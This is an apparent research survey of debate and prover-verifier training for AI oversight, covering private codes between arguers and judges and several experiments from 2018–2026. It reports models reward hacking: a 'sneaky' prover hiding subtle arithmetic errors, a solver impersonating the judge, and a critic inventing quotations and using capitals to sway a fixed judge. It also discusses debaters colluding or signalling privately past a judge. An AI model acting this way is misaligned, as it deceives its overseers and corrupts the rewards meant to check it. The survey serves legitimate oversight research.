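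The models did not always share the same habits. In the game with the pet, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, while GPT-5.2 described "light on" as a natural signal for a dog. Some models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Hayler and colleagues point out that alphabetical order can also reverse in translation, as in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). When they told the models to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace, the models consistently paid to remove the wall.

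Judges from other model families would catch some inherited conventions but may miss others, because most large models learn from overlapping collections of text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that some errors found against one judge also fool judges from another family. Rewriting the arguments before the judge reads them, for example by translating them or replacing their stock phrases, would test for a cue that all the models share, since a verdict that changes when only the wording has changed must have depended on the wording.

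## Whether opposed interests prevent private codes, 2018–2021

Cross-play and human readers can expose a private code once it exists. Debate might stop one from forming, because the two debaters receive opposite rewards. Suppose a judge has learned that right answers come with "Note that" and wrong ones with "Clearly". An arguer that shares the judge's payoff benefits from following this convention. A debater with a wrong answer loses whenever it writes "Clearly", so it learns to write "Note that" instead. The phrase then appears with both right and wrong answers, and a judge trained on correct labels stops relying on it. Chang and colleagues used the same idea against the comma code when they added a generator that could copy another's signals. To win, a debater needs something its opponent can't copy, such as a checkable fact or a flaw in the opponent's case.

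Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collude on a consistent story in which both lie. Opposite rewards undermine this collusion, because either debater can win by exposing it. Debaters that remember earlier debates can't trade favours either, since whatever one gains the other loses. Neither debater has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped training would end with both telling the truth as convincingly as they could.

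However, the judge is also a player in debate, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) models as a three-player game. Each debater's loss is minus the probability that it wins, so if the judge always picks a winner, the two losses add up to −1 and the debaters can't both gain. The judge's loss is minus the probability that it picks the correct answer. In every debate with one right answer, the judge therefore shares an interest with the debater who has that answer. The two can benefit from an arbitrary convention if the other debater can't imitate it.

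Economic models also give reasons for doubt. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who know the same facts, have conflicting interests and lose more by telling bigger lies. Equilibria in which the receiver learns everything exist, but Vaccari finds them implausible. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), the senders can be indifferent between two equilibria, and competition helps the receiver in only one of them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that if messages are free and unverifiable, receivers may also start to ignore senders who serve only themselves, so opposed interests can destroy a code without replacing it with anything informative.

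### Debates before a fixed judge

In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers kept the judge fixed, so it could not adopt a convention with the debaters. The debaters did not learn either. For each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations and chose a pixel based on the judge's verdicts.

In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each picture and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. In the other version, the liar named no digit and won if the digit the judge rated highest out of all ten was wrong.

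| Pixels | First to move | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar names no digit | Honest player wins, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

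The judge's accuracy rose even more with four pixels, from 48.2% to 85.2%, than with six. Part of each rise came from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten, which is easier. When it chose among all ten, debate raised its accuracy only to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

These results are evidence that an honest player can beat a liar when both are free to exploit the same judge. They provide little evidence on private codes, because a frozen classifier can't learn that a pixel in the top left corner means "I am honest". The players could only use quirks that the judge already had, and both could search for them.

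Moving last was an advantage. With six pixels, moving second raised the honest player's win rate by 3 percentage points when the liar had named a digit and by 14 points when it had not. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both sides speak at once, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go.

### When a meaningless marker cancels

An invented example shows when competition neutralises an arbitrary signal. Suppose a judge gives a debater 1 point for each piece of good evidence and, through an accident of training, 2 points for a marker with no content. The honest debater has 6 points of evidence and the liar has 5.

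| Who can use the marker | Honest debater | Liar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | 8 | 7 | Right |
| Only the last speaker, who is the honest debater | 8 | 5 | Right |
| Only the last speaker, who is the liar | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| Only the critic of a proposed answer, who is the liar | 6 | 7 | Wrong |

If both debaters can use the marker, its bonus cancels out. The last speaker might use the marker "my opponent has no reply to this", which only works if the opponent can't reply. Holding the debate twice, with the order reversed, fixes this, and the honest debater gets 14 points in total while the liar gets 12. But reversing the order doesn't help if only one role can use the marker. A critic can write "the first error is in line 12" whether or not there is an error, and a defender may have no equivalent. Whichever model plays the critic gets the bonus, so the judge rejects too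 many right answers.

Even a marker that both sides can use does harm if it takes space from evidence. Suppose each debater may write six sentences and the judge rewards every repetition of the marker. Replacing a sentence of evidence with a marker gains a point whatever the opponent does. Both debaters end up with six markers and 12 points, and the judge has to guess because neither has given any evidence. Competition spreads the empty signal in this case because a debater that gave it up alone would lose.

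Cancellation also offers no protection if the marker influences the judge's labels. Suppose both debaters use the marker in 80 debates out of 100, only the honest one uses it in 10, and only the liar uses it in the other 10. In those last 20 debates, the side with the marker always wins, by 8 to 5 or by 7 to 6. Training the judge on correct answers shrinks the marker's bonus, because the marker is on the right side in only half of the 20. Training it on its own verdicts increases the bonus, because the side with the marker is labeled correct in all 20. Opposed rewards affect what the debaters write but don't correct the labels. Human verdicts have the same weakness if the marker sways people too.

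Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics*, trained two opposed agents alongside a judge, which learned from correct labels to classify claims such as "Michael Jordan is a professional basketball player" as true or false. One agent always argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false, each by selecting chains of facts from a database. The judge's scores for the individual chains determined the agents' rewards.

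In a survey, people judged ten claims from the chains alone. The majority agreed with the judge on all ten and was right about nine. Ten claims are not many, but people could hardly have done so well if the chains had formed a private code. The agents were unusually constrained, since they could choose which recorded facts to show but could not make any up.

### One arguer with partly opposed interests

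A lone arguer can also have an interest in misleading its judge. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, pair a *prover*, which always argues for "yes", with a *verifier*, a judge that learns to predict the correct answer. Given a question *x*, the prover sends a message *z*, and the verifier gives each answer a probability *p*. If *y* is the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, training minimises the averages of these losses:

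- verifier: −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)
- prover: −log *p*(1 | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If the correct answer is "yes", both players have a loss of 0.11. If it is "no", the verifier's loss is 2.30 and the prover's is still 0.11. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Such a prover gains nothing from the comma code, because revealing that the answer is "no" never reduces its loss.

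Anil and colleagues look for protocols that are *complete*, meaning some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Soundness rules out accepting a meaningless signal, since a prover could send that signal for any question.

### Who commits first

Whether the players arrive at such a protocol depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when they learn the question. A player who commits first takes into account that the other will choose the best reply. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders:

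| Order of events | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then question | Yes | No | Players may fail to coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover withholds all information |
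| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Verifier ignores prover |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Verifier ignores prover |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Verifier ignores prover |
| Question, then both players at once | No | No | Verifier ignores prover |

In the last four rows, the verifier receives the question before it chooses a strategy. It can then choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct, and doesn't need to check an argument.

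A prover that commits to its strategy first does best by being uninformative. Suppose half of the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier learns to reject every "no" with certainty, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only assign each answer a 50% probability, and the prover's loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

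A verifier that commits first can in effect set a rule, such as saying yes only if the prover shows it a blue plus. The prover's best reply is to show one whenever it can. If the rule accepted a meaningless signal, the prover would send that signal even when the correct answer was no, so the verifier does better with a sound rule. When both players choose at once, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the messages and the prover sends noise. In that second case, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the prover's messages are ignored and contain nothing the verifier could use.

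The proof assumes that the verifier can learn a rule that never errs. Hammond and Adam-Day examine verifiers that randomise and sometimes make mistakes. In one of their examples, a protocol is valid by the usual standard, which requires the error rates for "yes" and "no" cases to add up to less than 1, but it is not an equilibrium because the prover gains by switching to messages that fool the verifier more often. They restore the match between equilibria and valid protocols by scoring both players on their worst cases instead of their average.

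*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a later, language-model version in which the verifier still trains before the prover in each round. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the verifier-first theorem to arguers that rewrite another model's solution.

### A token that can't lie and a plus in a picture

Anil and colleagues tested the game on two small tasks. In the *binary erasure channel*, the prover sees a 0 or a 1, sends one of 16 tokens, and earns reward when the verifier answers 1. It cannot send token 1 after seeing a 0, or token 0 after seeing a 1, so token 1 proves that it saw a 1. The other 14 tokens are always available, which makes them cheap talk.

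Suppose that early in training the prover sends token 1 in half of the cases where it has seen a 1, token 0 in a fifth of the cases where it has seen a 0, and free tokens otherwise. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the prover has seen a 1 in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 38% of the cases where it sends a free token, so the verifier becomes less likely to accept free tokens. The prover now gains by sending token 1 more often and by avoiding token 0, which reveals that it has seen a 0. Once it sends token 1 in 90% of the cases where it has seen a 1 and never sends token 0, only 9% of free tokens correspond to a 1. In the end, the verifier accepts only token 1. Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent reaches this result, assuming that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

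A prover and verifier that share a reward have no opposed interests that might discourage a private code. They can let token 7 mean 1 and token 12 mean 0, or use any other free tokens.

The other task, FindThePlus, uses pictures of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels, each containing one plus of 3 × 3 pixels. The prover sees the whole picture and argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the picture, so the prover sends 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into places to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If not, it sent the location of a patch that resembled one as closely as possible, and the verifier rejected it.

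The messages were still in an arbitrary code, because the game's rewards do not determine which 32 numbers stand for which place. The researchers worked out what the messages meant by plotting where the verifier looked, and they had restricted its view to simple shifts across the picture partly to make those plots clearer. An unreadable message could do little damage because the verifier then checked the pixels. Opposed interests led the players to send messages that pointed to checkable evidence, but gave them no reason to make the messages readable to people.

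Opposed interests did not help on every small task either. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and links) have the same structure. Neither the one-message game nor debate improved the verifier's accuracy. A verifier that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which the one-message game does not allow.

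### Freezing the verifier

The verifier's accuracy during training doesn't show whether it checks anything. If the prover cooperates, the pair can use tokens 7 and 12 as a code for the answer, and the verifier will be right every time. Even an opposed prover may give the answer away, for example by sending slightly different messages when it is no. If those differences change, the verifier can learn the new ones, so its accuracy may stay high.

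Anil and colleagues freeze the verifier after training, then optimise against it by either training the prover further or directly adjusting the numbers in its messages to make the verifier more likely to accept. A frozen verifier that relied on a telltale pattern in the prover's messages can't adapt when the pattern disappears. The test also checks whether the players have reached the verifier-first equilibrium, since the prover searches for its best reply to a fixed verifier.

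| Task | Training | "Yes" cases accepted | "No" cases rejected, prover trained further | "No" cases rejected, messages adjusted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary erasure channel | Partly opposed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary erasure channel | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Partly opposed | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| FindThePlus | Cooperative | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Anil and colleagues report the rejection figures as "precision" of 1.0, 0.99 or 0.0. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct, so it can't be 0 for a verifier that accepts every true "yes". In their captions, they call the same figures specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects. That reading fits, because the cooperative verifiers said "yes" to everything once the prover tried to fool them. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, their precision in the usual sense would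 have been 50%.

Unlike cross-play, this test can catch a convention that all training runs share, because the prover searches for anything the verifier will accept. It still requires questions with known answers, and the search can miss a false proof that the verifier would accept. The reported scores are also best cases. In FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported the best moment from the best of four runs. On the binary erasure channel, they continued training until the verifier passed. The results show that training with partly opposed interests can produce a robust verifier on small tasks, but not how reliably.

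### Debaters that have to learn what the judge accepts

An equilibrium describes players who already know how to respond to one another, but debaters in training have to learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model this process as online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time. In each round, one debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer and argues for it, and the other, the Responder, argues against it. Both then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the Proposer's wrong predictions.

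In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every time, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. If the Proposer uses the decisive one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the other, the judge gives whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer begins with a random answer and argument, and changes them only after a loss.

The Responder always loses to a decisive argument for the right answer, so all its strategies, including conceding every time, are equally good in the worst case. In a quarter of runs, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, the Responder concedes, and the Proposer repeats its mistake in every later round. If the Responder instead minimises *regret*, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, it objects whenever an objection would work, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5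 mistakes on average.

Minimising regret doesn't always prevent avoidable mistakes. In another example, one question is easy because the judge reveals its answer after any debate. On the other questions, the Proposer can't know which argument will hold up, so in the worst case even its best strategy loses half of the debates. A Proposer that guesses at random whenever the easy question returns therefore also counts as optimal by this worst-case standard. If only the easy question comes up, that Proposer is wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This is weaker evidence against debate than it seems, because an opposed Proposer that remembered the first verdict would also make at most one mistake, and that strategy is also optimal by the worst-case standard.

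Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters, but they assume that these debaters pursue the truth. Irving and colleagues had objected to rewarding joint honesty because nobody can specify it in advance, and Lechner and colleagues' theory doesn't supply such a reward. Its judge also follows a fixed rule, so the debaters can't establish a new convention with it.

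In theory, errors by the judge are more worrying, and they hurt even cooperating debaters. Suppose every question has the same answer and random arguments lead to a correct verdict three times in four. Debaters that predict the most common verdict so far make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. Now suppose a third of the verdicts are wrong regardless of the arguments. The chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information about the answer. Over 300 rounds, the roughly 100 verdicts that are wrong regardless of the arguments lead to an average of 150 mistakes.

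Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that debaters can learn with *d* mistakes when the judge is reliable, but on which *k* bad verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* bad labels cause about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst-case results, which assume that the errors fall where they do the most damage. Occasional random errors by a judge would usually do less harm, but training debaters to win rewards them for finding a judge's consistent errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another theoretical result that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that juries of varied judges may reduce the risk.

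## Language models trained to persuade model judges, 2024–2026

Anil and colleagues' provers sent tokens or lists of numbers. From 2024, researchers ran similar games with language models that argue in ordinary English, so people could also check the arguments. The experiments differ in whether the judge kept learning while the arguers trained, and in where the judge's labels came from.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. The researchers wanted solutions that a much weaker model could check, hoping that people could check them too.

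### Helpful and sneaky provers

The researchers divided the problems, all with known answers, between a small verifier, which scores solutions, and a large prover, which writes them. They then repeated four steps:

1. They train a fresh copy of the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so that it gives the right one a higher score. The known answers settle which is which.
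2. They take a fresh copy of the prover and tell it, at random for each problem, to be helpful or sneaky. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
3. They keep the verifier fixed and train the prover on its scores. A helpful prover earns most for right solutions that score highly, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that score highly.
4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Some of the new solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

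Only this data carries over between rounds. The verifier therefore always learns from true labels, and the prover always trains against a verifier that stays fixed during each round.

The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. In an early round, its wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade included several paragraphs on what the word "lemonade" implies. In a later round, it had to work out how much paint two flatmates needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. Its only error was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and calculated each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75.

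The verifiers also became harder to fool. To test them, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were always sneaky. After the first round, none of these provers learned within 8,000 training steps to fool verifiers that had a hundredth of their pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute took longer to fool in later rounds, but two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded against them for several rounds. The researchers note that other attacks might work better.

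### Three rewards and a tell

The researchers tried three ways of rewarding the prover. Suppose it writes four solutions to a problem, with an average score of 1:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative reward, helpful | Relative reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky | Persuasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Right | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
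| Wrong | 2.0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The *relative* reward ("signed relative convincingness" in the paper) is −1 for any solution with a below-average score, whether or not the solution is correct. For other solutions, it is the score minus the average if the solution fits the prover's role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't. The *gated* reward ("correctness-gated convincingness") is the verifier's score if the solution fits the role and −2 otherwise. The persuasion-only version has no roles, and its reward is just the verifier's score.

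The relative reward worked best. Under the gated reward, a sneaky prover can raise its reward from −2 to −1 by giving a wrong answer, even if its solution hardly convinces the verifier. These sneaky provers quickly began giving wrong answers but only slowly became convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two prover roles soon settled into distinct styles, which the verifier could use to tell them apart.

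Suppose helpful solutions open with "First, we" and sneaky ones with "To begin". Most correct solutions in the verifier's data come from helpful provers and most wrong ones from sneaky provers, so the verifier can label nearly all of them from the opening words without checking any arithmetic. The convention is arbitrary, even though the labels are correct, because swapping the two openings would work just as well.

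To see how different the styles had become, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured the probability that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. Under the relative reward, this probability reached almost 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last. Under the gated reward, it remained high in every round.

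The classifier shows that a tell was available, but not that the verifier relied on it. Some indirect evidence suggests that it did. Under the gated reward, sneaky provers needed fewer training steps to succeed in the third round than in the first, although they should have needed more. However, the researchers had tuned the training data mix for the relative reward, not the gated one, which could also explain the difference.

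A difference in style that reveals the sneaky prover should be unstable, because the next sneaky prover gains by copying the helpful style, as a debater copies its opponent's marker. This may be why the styles converged under the relative reward, which rewards a sneaky prover for being wrong only when it is also convincing.

### How small the verifier should be

In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The results changed little when the researchers raised this to about a sixtieth. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When one problem asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and then answered "385 dollars". (The father is 45.)

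A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, either here or with a very small verifier. But they suspect that a very small verifier can't check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, building the judge and the debaters from the same model is itself a risk.

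### Forty-five seconds per solution

To find out whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers had 75 contractors judge whether each one was valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of training. The researchers excluded four contractors whose answers were no better than guesses and collected 15,983 judgments.

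Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, the prover was much better at maths than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Both kinds of training included the same small KL penalty towards the starting model, so the penalty alone can't explain why the helpful prover's solutions stayed legible. Having a small verifier check the solutions seems to have helped, even though the verifier was never trained on human verdicts.

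The time limit makes this a test of length as well as clarity. Solutions from the model rewarded only for correct answers had grown longer, so some contractors may have run out of time.

Other results about people come from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy between rounds. The finding that later sneaky solutions fooled people more often comes from this pilot, although the paper's abstract states it without the caveat. The human evidence that an equally large verifier leads to less legible solutions also comes from the pilot.

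The pilot also tested the persuasion-only reward, which the prover earned for any solution with a high score, while the verifier still learned from true labels. The prover's accuracy took longer to collapse over the rounds, so the verifiers had improved to some extent. However, people judged solutions from three successive rounds about equally well. Fatigue might have hidden an improvement, and the researchers conclude only that they lack enough evidence of one.

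### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee give the accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by first training a *solver* for accuracy alone, then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward if it made a wrong answer look especially convincing. A sneaky translator, which had the right answer, wrote convincing solutions that reached wrong answers. As before, the verifier learned from true labels in every round.

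The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single prover trained with a method close to the original got 22.3%. The gap overstates the benefit of a separate translator if, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the single prover did badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. The translator's text became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found it easier to check.

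### Debaters and lone persuaders

The OpenAI provers argued alone, and their training required known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded debaters without known answers. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate studies and then kept fixed. Two copies of a smaller model read a short story and defended different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in the answer that debater defended.

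The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. The researchers also trained *consultants*, which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. Consultants became more persuasive too, but training them did not make the judge more accurate. Most of debate's advantage seemed to come from letting the judge see both sides, since the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read two consultants who had not seen each other's speeches.

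Arnesen and colleagues then gave the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Across stages of training, debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned evidently worked only on the judge they trained with. By the end of training, the debaters used nearly twice as many quoted words, which would help any judge. However, both judges come from OpenAI, so this test could miss a weakness they share.

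One published transcript contains an older kind of language drift. A fully trained debater repeats "It's not big, but" dozens of times in the middle of a quotation. The judge was never trained on these debates, so it could not have learned a meaning for the repetition.

### A critic that turned to capitals

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained larger models at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better, for example by exploiting the judge's errors.

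One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played two roles. As Alice, it solved a competition maths problem, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice got 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers never updated the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right:

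| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63). The gap is only 4.67 percentage points, so the gain was about 2 points.

Without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak while Alice's reward kept rising. Alice learned to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

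Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but later rarely did. One version of the prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference because Bob's reward depended only on votes against Alice. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which can help a judge, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. In runs with a weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis.

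Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post on the same work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes Bob demanding that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It compares Bob's intended role to that of a highly motivated defence attorney. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie as long as Alice improves, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They acknowledge that they did not intend Bob's use of capitals and bold type.

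The method also depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, although Bob could still reason privately at any length. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

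Kenton and colleagues also report that another team's concurrent experiment, with a similar design, raised accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think part of the difference may be that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Developers could avoid some of this behaviour if a critic that doesn't train worked equally well, but the evidence on that conflicts. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debates with a fixed critic did no better than Alice alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

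Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 with a method that takes less compute because it trains no models. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then worked out what would happen if each side picked the ones that a fixed judge scored most in its favour. On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding critiques prevented this, but picking the most effective critiques did not significantly improve accuracy further.

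The study's main analysis covered only 28 questions, and some effects of better critiques may have been too small to detect. Arcadia Alignment also notes that picking from samples can't show how a trick learned on one question carries over to others.

That limitation could matter a great deal. In DeepMind's experiments, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller for models rewarded by the judge than for models rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge makes the same errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that works on one problem may therefore work on most others, and training rewards it each time.

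### Convention or exploitation?

The judge already preferred long or emphatic critiques before Bob started training, so another signal would not have worked as well as Bob's capitals. The capitals were not a code that Bob and the judge developed together, because this judge, like the fixed judge in the digit experiment, never changed and so could not learn one.

Capitals and bold type also keep their usual meaning of emphasis, so a person reading the transcript can see what Bob is doing. His behaviour is better described as exploiting a fixed judge with a persuasive style that has little content. Alice exploits the judge too, by impersonating it.

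This affects the choice of remedy. If developers retrain the judge on correct answers, it should learn to ignore the capitals, because Bob attacks right and wrong solutions alike. But a judge that learns during training can also learn to rely on new cues, as the OpenAI verifier may have done. Kenton and colleagues think that, as models become more capable, debate is more likely to keep working than repeated updates to the judge.

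Another remedy is to let Alice reply. In the main protocol, Bob sees Alice's solution and has the last word. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. A rebuttal from Alice made this judge's verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But Alice's rebuttals also used bold type, capitals and accusations. As with the meaningless marker, giving both sides the same trick can make verdicts fairer without improving the arguments.

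The researchers paired versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training to see whether each was still improving. All the versions came from a single run, so the test was not designed to reveal habits specific to that run. Rewriting the critiques without capitals and bold type would check Bob's style more directly, but it would not catch invented quotations, which the judge has to compare with Alice's solution.

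### A prover that hardly moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) updated the judge throughout training. They tested *prover–estimator debate*, a 2025 proposal meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a step too hard to check. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator, which acts as the judge, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the smaller claim on which it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough to check.

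Both players started as copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and the claims were answers to questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, labelled the final claims by checking them several times and taking a majority vote. The estimator trained on these labels in every iteration, minimising the squared difference between its probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover trained only in every fifth iteration, so it had about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

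Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a run with a larger model, it gave every claim a probability near 50%, which gives a squared difference of about 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did little better.

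Guan and Hou state in their abstract that the agents converged on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, but their results don't support the claim about exploitation. They note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same, and a prover that has barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator.

Low KL divergence doesn't rule out a code between the prover and the judge, since using phrases like "Note that" and "Clearly" as signals would add little to the divergence. But a successful code would have raised the prover's reward. The prover's claims also drifted away from the question in a way that suggests incompetence. In the sample debate, a smaller claim wasn't directly connected to the claim it was supposed to support.

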